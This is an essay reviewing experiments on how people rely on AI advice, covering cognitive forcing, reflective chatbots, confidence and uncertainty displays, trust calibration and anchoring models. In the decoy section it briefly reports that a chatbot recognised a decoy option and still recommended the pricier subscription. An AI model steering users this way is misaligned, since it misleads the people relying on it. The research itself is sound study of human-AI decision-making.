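*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

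People given partial explanations followed fewer incorrect suggestions than people given none, and people given full explanations followed even fewer. This fits less well with the idea that leaving something out makes people think than with the account based on effort. A full explanation of a route might let someone add up the lengths and see that the total is wrong, while a partial one leaves them with more to do. As in the 2021 experiment, people with a high need for cognition benefited more.

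De Jong, who led this research, adds that people engaged with the forcing when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. This supports the worry that forcing helps least where people most need to catch a mistake. A careful person can check the answers to both tasks, unlike a prediction about whether a borrower will repay a loan. The main result concerns incorrect suggestions, so we can't tell from it whether people also became more suspicious of correct ones.

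### Reviewing an AI's plan

People now often use AI to produce whole documents, which have no single answer to accept or reject. Many systems first write a plan and then carry it out. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing people to think about the plan would help them find its flaws.

In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including the errors. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the forcing questions, then rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting flawed work as over-reliance.

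One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, usually by choosing from a short list. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most. The difference between them was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore shows that one forcing design can work better than another, but its main comparison doesn't show that either works better than none.

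A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the assumptions group significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. But it also put all four groups in the reverse order of the raw results, and showed people being more accurate on the flawed plans, where the raw results show them being less accurate. The simplest explanation is that the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback were swapped. If so, the assumptions group did do better than the control group.

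People's preferences did not match what worked, though the mismatch is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, users found the what-if exercise more helpful, but in the survey its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the assumptions exercise. The highest ratings came from people who did both exercises, but doing both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each exercise, six preferred assumptions and four preferred what-if. One interviewee complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

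This study is fairly encouraging on the main objection. The control group was the most likely to reject error-free work and the assumptions group the least likely, though these differences were not significant. Overall mental workload also did not differ significantly between the groups. An exercise that directs people to a specific part of the AI's reasoning may avoid some of the general wariness that a delay or having to answer first can create.

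### Questions in place of statements

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested an AI that turned its explanations into questions. About 200 people judged whether arguments were logically valid, with either the questions, ordinary explanations or no feedback from the AI. The questions improved their judgement more than the explanations did.

Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives an example from the study. One argument was that violent video games cause aggression, because a player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The AI's question was whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive.

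This looks like cognitive forcing because readers have to supply the answer themselves. But the question also hints strongly at the answer, since hardly anyone would say yes. Some of the benefit may come from that hint, and if the AI had misjudged the argument, its leading question could presumably mislead people just as effectively. People may also have become too suspicious of sound arguments, even though they got better at spotting flawed ones.

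Pareek and colleagues count this design as a use of the *framing effect*, our tendency to respond differently to the same content when its wording changes. On that reading, Danry and colleagues used one bias to counter the habit of accepting what an AI tells us. The two camps therefore have more in common than they first seem to, since a designer can also make people think by means they don't notice.

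### A chatbot that only asks questions

The largest experiment here had a slightly different aim, which was to test whether AI help can protect people from their own biases. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies psychology to public policy, ran it in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. The first had no AI. The second could click to consult a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The third got the chatbot's advice more directly, though BIT describes this group in two ways, as seeing advice by default and as having to message the chatbot before answering. The fourth used the same chatbot, instructed to ask questions that encouraged reflection and not to give answers.

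BIT wrote each scenario in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. For example, participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Half were told they had already paid a non-refundable $300, and the other half $30. The money is gone either way, so letting the amount affect the choice is the *sunk cost fallacy*.

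Another scenario tested *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver took the route that was less often late, and the passenger either caught or missed the flight. Participants then chose a route for the next trip. A third scenario was a standard anchoring test, in which people estimated the number of babies born each day in the United States (about 9,900) after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000.

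The table shows how far the irrelevant detail moved people's answers, so smaller numbers mean less bias. The first two rows are in percentage points, and the last shows the difference in the median estimate.

| | No AI | Advice on request | Direct advice | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

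Direct advice significantly reduced all three biases. Advice on request clearly helped only with anchoring. The chatbot that asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the biases, though it should have done better if people mainly needed a push to think.

In these scenarios the chatbot's advice was mostly good, so people did well by following it. In a fourth scenario, direct advice made people more susceptible to a *decoy*. Participants chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one, and half also saw a clearly inferior option at the higher price, which tends to make the expensive subscription look better. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot could correctly identify the decoy and still recommend the expensive subscription. The chatbot that asked questions did not significantly increase the decoy's effect. Withholding answers therefore protects people from bad advice,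 although it also deprives them of good advice.

The questions did have one clear effect, on how participants judged two versions of the trolley problem. Someone can save five people by killing one, in one version by switching a train to another track and in the other by pushing a man off a bridge. People usually approve of switching the train much more often than pushing the man. The reflective chatbot narrowed this gap by about 14 points, perhaps because it led people to notice how similar the cases are. Their more consistent judgments may not be more accurate, however, because many philosophers think the cases differ morally.

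BIT also gave everyone two new scenarios without any AI and found no significant differences between the groups. Neither the advice nor the questions had taught people to resist these biases, at least after one brief exposure.

Uneven dropout is a serious caveat to these results. Of the people with no AI, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those with direct advice and 65% of those with the reflective chatbot. The people who dropped out also differed from those who finished. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

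### Time, habit and expertise

The drop-out rates suggest that forcing people to think for themselves burdens them. The median time to finish BIT's survey was about six minutes with no AI and nearly ten with the reflective chatbot. Direct advice took just as long, partly because people had to wait for the chatbot's replies, so the extra time came from using this chatbot, whether or not it prompted reflection. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait added six and a half minutes to a block of 13 questions, in a study that took people 15 minutes on average.

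Whether such delays are worthwhile depends on how many errors they prevent and how serious those errors are. Half a minute is a short wait before a biopsy decision but far too long for a spelling suggestion. De Jong points out that many organisations measure their staff by output and buy AI systems to work faster. If a competing product offers the same advice without the delay, these organisations will be under pressure to choose it.

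The benefits may also fade. People learn to dismiss security warnings they see too often, and de Jong expects that they could learn to click through reflective questions too. Professionals who reflect only when software prompts them may never develop the habit, and would be left without it if their employer changed systems. A large part of the case for forcing people to think is that it preserves their skills over months or years, but most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show whether it does.

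How well forcing works may also depend on experience. A novice may learn a lot from having to answer first, while an expert who can judge the advice directly may find it tedious or feel that it implies she is incompetent. An interface could adjust the amount of forcing to each person, but it would have to estimate their competence, as the steering schemes do. De Jong notes that such adjustment would take away some of professionals' control over their own development, and asks whether the system, the employer or the professionals themselves should decide who gets the extra prompting.

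## The case for informing people openly and leaving the weighing to them

Designers who steer people's reliance on AI and designers who force people to think both decide in advance how a person should handle the AI's advice. Supporters of open information would leave that decision to the person. They want the interface to show whatever bears on the AI's reliability, such as its confidence in the current case, the kinds of cases it handles badly, and the evidence for and against its answer. A dermatologist, for example, would then decide how much weight to give the AI's label for a lesion.

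The main reason to inform people openly and let them weigh the information is that they often know things the system can't take into account. A patient may tell a dermatologist that a mole has started to itch, which the photograph doesn't show. A steering scheme that rates the dermatologist as the weaker judge will still show her the AI's answer first, but if she sees that the AI is only 70% confident, she can weigh that against the itch. Open information also works without an estimate of how good each user's judgment is. Some supporters think people are owed this information regardless of its effect on accuracy.

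But informing people openly requires more of them. They have to notice the information, understand it and compare it with a realistic view of their own ability. Few of Ma and colleagues' participants seemed to have such a view.

### Displayed confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test of this approach. They gave 72 participants an income-prediction task like the one Ma and colleagues used later, but with eight facts about each person whose income was being predicted. After 20 practice cases, participants did 40 more, giving their own answer to each before choosing between it and the AI's. Half the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example "8 times out of 10". These figures were accurate, and the researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each confidence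 level between 50% and 100%.

Without confidence figures, people chose the AI's answer about equally often however confident it was. When the figures were shown, people chose it more often if the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often if it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. They had no answer to anchor on, so the confidence figure must have guided them.

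Better calibration did not raise joint accuracy. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it anyway, so the display could change few answers. When it was unsure, people who relied on their own judgement instead were slightly less accurate than the AI.

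Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence displays would help more if the person and the AI knew different things. They tried to create this difference by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling participants that the model lacked it. People relied on this model as much as on the full one, which was reasonable, since it was only one percentage point less accurate. The extra fact may have given people too little advantage over the model. With nine people in each of its eight versions, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

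Another nine people saw a chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down, with no confidence figure. Weak or mixed contributions were meant to alert them to a shaky prediction. The chart had no visible effect on when they relied on the AI, but nine people are too few to rule one out.

### Uncertainty in written answers

A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, and a single confidence figure doesn't show the reader which ones to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) examines the "calibration gap" between how confident people are in a model's answers and how confident the model is. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, reports that people generally overestimate the accuracy of these answers, but are better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the explanations convey the model's uncertainty.

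The way a system words its doubt affects how people respond. In an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) found that first-person expressions of doubt, like the one in its title, made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. An impersonal phrase such as "there is uncertainty, but" was less effective at reducing reliance on wrong answers.

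Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three displays with more detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. A control group saw only the answers. A second group also saw one uncertainty score for each answer. A third saw a diagram that broke each answer into arguments for and against its central claim, with a score for each argument. The fourth saw individual words shaded red according to how unlikely the model had been to choose them.

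Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. These participants seem to have used the AI's own account of its doubts instead of checking, so showing evidence for and against an answer may not make people more critical. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

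The shading may have backfired because unshaded words looked safe. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, since a model may split probability between two synonyms but assign a high probability to a false date. The three displays differed in appearance, level of detail and how the researchers estimated the uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered.

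*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) also found little benefit in highlighting uncertain text, which had the least effect on reliance of the three interventions tested and worsened people's impressions of the system. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved appropriate reliance, and only on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

### How people learn to read a confidence display

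A new user of an AI doesn't know whether it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people find out. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

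The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 200 participants to one of four versions of it, which differed in what their confidence figures meant:

| Version of the AI | When it was more likely right than wrong | Accuracy of people's judgements, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
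| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who used the figures perfectly would have scored about 97%. People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence, and so eventually did as well as with the standard version. Those with the overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right, but only 19% by the last ten trials.

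In the reversed version, higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. At first, people accepted 51% of its right answers (the "hit rate") and 68% of its wrong ones (the "false alarm rate"). By the last ten trials, they accepted 73% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. The improvement was large but varied widely between people. Over the last 20 trials, 44% failed to get above 60% accuracy, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions.

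Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. Each person converts the AI's stated confidence into a perceived chance that it is right:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *s* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *s* is how strongly they respond to the AI's stated confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *s* = 1 takes that confidence at face value. The model's average estimates for people at the start were *b* = 0.60 and *s* = 0.69, so a stated 50% felt like 65% and a stated 90% felt like 89%.

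After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability they had given that the AI was right. The change in *s* also depends on how far the AI's stated confidence was from 50%. Suppose an average beginner sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence. At the learning rates estimated for the overconfident AI, the person will treat the next stated 90% as about 82%.

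To learn the reversed version, people had to bring *s* below zero. Those who learned it adjusted *s* about 30 times faster after the AI's mistakes than those who didn't. Both groups started out expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, and many people never stopped expecting it.

A designer can't permanently set what a confidence display means to people who see it repeatedly, because they will gradually reinterpret the figures if they find out how the answers turned out. Deliberately inflated confidence, of the kind Vodrahalli and colleagues tested, would then probably lose much of its effect. For the same reason, a display that is unintentionally but consistently somewhat overconfident may do less harm after a month than on the first day. Errors that vary between types of cases would presumably be harder to learn, and a software update could make what people had learned obsolete.

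All this depends on feedback, which the experiment provided after every trial. A dermatologist gets laboratory results for the lesions she removes but may never learn whether she was right to leave the others. Participants also couldn't form their own view of each case, and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. Learning in a real job could take much longer than the experiment's 50 trials.

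### Disclosing the AI's limitations

Another option is to explain an AI's weaknesses to people before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who each rated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that had influenced that score, and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those the model had learned from. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, so the prediction deserved caution even though it looked decisive.

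The introduction to the system came in five versions. One had no example predictions, and three others had confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. The fifth had one of each and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

Only this last version made a reliable difference, and only compared with the version without examples. It affected people's ratings of individual predictions, but not their general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for how trusting people had been beforehand. Even for individual predictions, it affected calibration under some measures of the AI's performance but not others. It made no difference whether the examples showed the AI being confident or unsure.

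People's ratings in Ventura and colleagues' study also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants weren't told the correct diagnoses, and most lay people can't diagnose melanoma from a photograph. Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly, but they found out after every trial whether the AI had been right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Which of the five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case ratings were, while the introduction explained only about another 3%. But the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. If everyone had rated every prediction at 70%, they would have looked well calibrated on some sets and badly calibrated on others without having noticed anything. The set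 explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction another 5%.

Disclosure can also move trust in the wrong direction. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who received support for calibrating their trust rated their trust in an underconfident AI's accuracy at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.0 among people without the support. Their trust should have been higher, because an underconfident AI is right more often than its stated confidence suggests. People may hear that a system's confidence is inaccurate and conclude that the system is bad.

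### Information as a trust cue

People often interpret displayed evidence using the same mental shortcuts that steering tries to exploit. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, use the term "trustworthiness cue" for anything in a system that can contribute to a judgement of trust. A confidence score is a cue, but so are an attractive layout and a regulator's certificate. People can work out what a cue really implies, or they can apply a rule of thumb:

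- An AI that can explain itself must be capable.
- An AI that gives numbers must be intelligent.
- If an authority has approved it, it must be good.
- Machines are more reliable than people.

People fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to think more carefully. The same display may therefore inform a specialist but mislead a tired novice, and adding more information can make this inequality worse.

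Liao and Sundar propose choosing cues more carefully. They call a cue "warranted" if the designer uses it truthfully, it reflects something relevant about the model, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. A designer can test the last condition by making the model better or worse and checking whether people's trust changes to match. If that test takes too many resources, they suggest asking whether the users are able and willing to analyse the cue or, failing that, whether it avoids triggering a rule of thumb with no good basis. For example, many people think an AI is good if it agrees with them. That rule may be acceptable for an expert, whose own answers are usually right, but not for a beginner.

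They also think designers can make people's mental shortcuts more reliable. Since first impressions act as anchors, a system could show its performance figures when people first start using it. To guard against dishonest designers, they favour cues that are expensive to produce, such as certification by an established review board, though smaller companies may struggle to afford them.

This answer makes informing people more like steering them, because the designer is again using anchoring to influence trust. But the anchor is now a true fact about the AI that the user can see and question, and the designer doesn't adjust it case by case to get a particular decision from the user. The anchor may also be weak. Ventura and colleagues told participants the AI's overall accuracy at the start, and the participants' later ratings did not simply follow it.

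### Whether trust calibration is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that the goal assumed so far, matching trust to how often the AI is right, makes sense only for some decisions. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the tool's answer was sound, but the answer was only about distance, and it might have been wiser to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

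Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and the probabilities are at least knowable. In a *large-world* problem, people can't list all the options or outcomes, and may not be sure what they want. They give three reasons why trust calibration doesn't fit large-world problems:

- It needs a correct answer against which to judge the AI, and there may not be one.
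- It needs that standard to stay still, but talking to an AI can change a person's beliefs and goals.
- It takes the options and objectives as given, although working them out is often the hardest part.

Benk and Sokol add that following advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle a difficult decision. People also adopt rules, rely on routines or proceed in small steps. AI could therefore help at three levels: choosing between options, choosing a strategy for making the decision, and working out what the goals and alternatives are. Most decision aids help only with the first, and Benk and Sokol want more help with the other two.

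Benk and Sokol consider two objections. The first is that people naturally judge decisions by their results, and would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success however well the hiker had reasoned. They accept that this makes their proposal hard to put into practice. The second is that trust calibration may only need a more rigorous definition, such as the comparison with an ideal decision-maker that Guo and colleagues proposed. Benk and Sokol reply that this comparison requires known goals and a best possible answer, so it works only once someone has settled what the problem is.

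Their argument does not undermine most of the experiments on AI advice, because those experiments use questions with right answers, such as a person's income, the carbohydrates in a meal or the share of tumour cells in an image. Benk and Sokol say trust calibration is useful for such problems, but they object that researchers have applied it too widely. Their most recent example is *More is not better* (2026), in which Ojewale and colleagues applied it to visual uncertainty cues in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions made with language models.

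The argument does limit where any of these designs could be used. An adaptive scheme can't compare correctness likelihoods when a decision has no right answer, and many real decisions are partly like this. There is a right answer to whether a lesion is malignant, but whether a frail 90-year-old should have surgery for it depends on what she wants from the time she has left.

Benk and Sokol's alternative is still only a sketch. They report no experiment, and without right answers to check against, it is hard to say how anyone would show that an AI had helped. The problem of trust would also remain. A patient who asks an AI to list her options still has to decide whether the list is good, and she may anchor on it as she would on a recommendation.

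## Whether following AI advice is a bias at all

Schemes that steer people with anchoring assume that people give an AI's answer more weight when they see it first. If a dermatologist follows an AI only because she thinks its label is good evidence, she should give the label the same weight whenever she sees it, so showing it early would not increase its influence. Ganapini and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on a significant anchoring effect.

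The order in which people see evidence often affects their conclusions, though under probability theory it shouldn't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn, in which people sometimes gave too much weight to the earliest evidence and sometimes to the latest. Anchoring can steer people only if they overweight the earliest evidence. If they overweight the latest, showing the AI's answer first could weaken its influence.

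### Anchoring as excess weight

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave anchoring on AI advice a mathematical definition. Ganapini and colleagues cite this study in support of their System 1 nudge. Its model covers a choice between two options:

odds of an option = (data ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

The data ratio is how much more probable the facts of the case would be if that option were right than if the other were. The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's recommendation, and the prior ratio is how much more likely that option seemed than the other before any evidence. The person picks the option if its odds are above 1.

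When all three exponents equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine evidence. It assumes the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's. An exponent above 1 gives its term too much weight. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as β above 1, with correspondingly less weight on the data and the prior. Confirmation bias is γ above 1.

Suppose the two options start out equally likely, and the person's own evidence is 3 to 1 against the AI's answer. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the AI ratio is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33.

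| What the person believes about the AI | β | Odds for the AI's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 70% accurate | 1 | 2.33 / 3 = 0.78 | Overrule it |
| It is 70% accurate | 2 | 2.33² / 3 = 1.8 | Follow it |
| It is 85% accurate | 1 | 5.67 / 3 = 1.9 | Follow it |

The person in the middle row is biased, while the one in the bottom row weighs the evidence perfectly but has been misinformed if the AI is really 70% accurate. Anyone who sees only their decisions can't tell the two apart, because any β above 1 has the same effect as some higher belief about the AI's accuracy. Here, a β of 2 is equivalent to thinking that the AI is right about 84% of the time. Researchers therefore can't measure β without knowing how accurate people think the AI is.

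### An experiment on thinking time

Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI. They recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. Participants practised on 15 students, seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. To induce anchoring, the researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. The AI's real accuracy on new students was 66.5%.

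Participants then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction for eight of these students, so the predictions people saw were only 58.3% accurate. Each participant had 10 seconds per student in one block of cases and 15, 20 and 25 seconds in the other three, in random order.

People disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The fitted increase was 0.01, or one percentage point, per second (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.018). For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

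Rastogi and colleagues concluded that having more time reduces anchoring. Their evidence is limited because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so each percentage is based on at most 94 decisions.

A larger problem is that extra time would also help someone with no bias. Suppose a participant believes that the AI is 85% accurate and weighs its prediction correctly. After a quick look, their own evidence is 3 to 1 against the AI's answer, so the odds that the AI is right are 1.9 to 1 and they follow it. After reading everything, their evidence is 6 to 1 against the answer, so the odds drop to 0.94 to 1 and they overrule the AI. Their β was 1 throughout, and only the data ratio changed. The AI's prediction also appeared with the case every time, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if participants had seen it later.

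### Collins's objections

Collins argues that "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for what these participants did. The researchers misled them about the AI's accuracy, and he is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. The table above supports him in principle, since believing false information about the AI's accuracy and giving its advice too much weight produce the same decisions.

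It is less clear whether the false figure drove people's behaviour. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, told about half of their 377 participants that an AI was right roughly 76% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. The two groups later estimated its accuracy at 68% and 67% on average, and had used its advice in much the same way, so people may pay little attention to a stated accuracy. But Rastogi and colleagues' participants also saw the AI perform at its stated accuracy during practice, which is more convincing than a number in the instructions. I think Collins's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring what those participants believed.

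Collins also argues that disagreement with the AI is a poor measure of adjustment. When there are only two options, someone who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little ends up agreeing with it, but so does someone who defers to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to.

Numerical estimates are more informative because they show how far a person moved toward the AI's advice, but they don't show whether moving was a bias. Rosbach and colleagues treated how much weight pathologists' final answers gave the AI's estimate as the strength of the anchoring effect. Yet a pathologist who averaged her own estimate with that of an equally good AI would also give the AI's estimate a weight of about half, and would usually be more accurate for doing so.

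Collins's third objection is that people usually adjust too much. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter an algorithm's forecasts. People who could move each forecast by a limited amount did about as well as the algorithm alone, while those who could change ten forecasts made them worse. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

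Two large experiments estimated the exponents themselves, and both support him. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had certain chest conditions, with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, using the assessments of a panel of five specialists as the standard. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. Participants then saw the AI's prediction of whether the person was over 21 and could revise their estimate, but they left it unchanged 79% of the time.

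The last column below applies each pair of exponents to the earlier example, where the AI is 70% accurate and the evidence is 3 to 1 against it.

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Odds for the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Kovach and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

By Rastogi and colleagues' definition, this is the opposite of anchoring on the AI.

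These averages hide some cases in which people relied too much on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image has already made a radiologist suspicious, a prediction based on the same shadow gives her little new information. Radiologists who count the shadow twice can change their assessment too much, even though they generally give the AI little weight. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure. On average, the predictions did not improve their accuracy.

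Kovach and colleagues' participants reacted most strongly when the AI contradicted something they felt sure of. When they initially put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, their estimates averaged 2.5%. If the AI then said "over 21", the average rose to 32%. Under Bayes' rule, given the AI's true error rates, it should have risen to at most 7%. But the larger rise may not have been a mistake, because participants' first answers were right only 62% of the time overall, which gave people who felt certain good reason to doubt themselves.

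We can't tell from the exponents whether any of this is bias. Kovach and colleagues note that people who put a low weight on the AI may know how reliable it is and fail to apply Bayes' rule, or they may apply the rule correctly to a rough guess about its reliability.

Collins's third objection also leaves the case for steering mostly intact. Kovach and colleagues' participants always answered before seeing the advice, so they may have been anchored on their own answers. People could also underuse advice whenever it arrives but underuse it less when it comes first, in which case timing would still be useful for steering. Collins gives good reasons to doubt that people generally follow AI too much, but steering only requires that the order affect how much they follow it.

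### Anchoring as a sensible use of effort

Some psychologists accept that people adjust too little from an anchor but deny that this is irrational. Lieder and colleagues, whose work Rastogi and colleagues build on, call anchoring *resource-rational*, meaning that it makes good use of limited time and attention. Moving away from a starting value takes effort, and each further step improves the estimate by less. A sensible person stops when the next improvement would not justify the effort, even though their answer still leans towards the anchor.

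On this account, people should rely on the anchor more when time is short and less when mistakes have more serious consequences. The results from Rastogi and colleagues' experiment and from the pathologists are consistent with the prediction about time. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment fits the account less well, because paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchor's effect.

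If the account is right, using anchoring to steer people should work best on quick, low-stakes decisions. A doctor who knows that an error could kill someone has reason to keep adjusting, so the nudge would be weaker when the outcome matters most to a hospital.

People can also save effort by looking for less evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a perfectly rational person who sees an AI's advice and then decides how much more information to gather, given that gathering it takes effort. The paper proves that if only two states of the world are possible, such as ill or healthy, the advice never makes this person's decisions worse on average than having no AI. If three or more states are possible, the advice can make their decisions worse on average.

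In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of a condition that treatment helps slightly, a 60% chance of one that it makes worse, and a 10% chance of one that it helps a lot. Without an AI, the doctor would run tests. The AI's advice can make her sure enough to skip them, even though their results would have been useful. She values the saved effort more than the lost accuracy, but her patients do worse.

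This complicates any comparison between showing people the AI's advice before they answer and showing it after. A person who sees the advice first may examine the case less and so agree with the AI more often, without giving its advice excess weight. A designer could still count that as successful steering, but it would work by reducing how much people examine the case, so it might not affect someone who had to read the whole file anyway.

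The two-state result also suggests a way to detect real errors. If people know how accurate an AI is and only two answers are possible, but they still do worse on average with its advice than without it, rational economising can't explain their worse performance.

### Experiments that separate bias from deference

One clean test would use an uninformative anchor, such as an "AI estimate" that people know is random. Any shift in people's answers toward it would be anchoring. BIT's question about American births used a random number as this kind of anchor, but the number did not come from the AI.

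*The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, by Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, has a more relevant setting but does not include the test needed here. Participants searched for the best combination of settings on two dials, first alone and then with an AI helper that controlled one dial. Half of them could see the highest possible score, which changed how they worked with the helper. But that number was true and useful for deciding when to stop searching, and it did not come from the AI either.

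The other clean test is to show everyone the same information and change only the order. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *First Impressions* with AI summaries of product reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted each other.

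The AI summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.4 points when it came after. Most of the difference came from negative summaries, which moved people by 1.5 points when they came first and 0.6 when second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first, and that only the reviews can move them away from an existing anchor.

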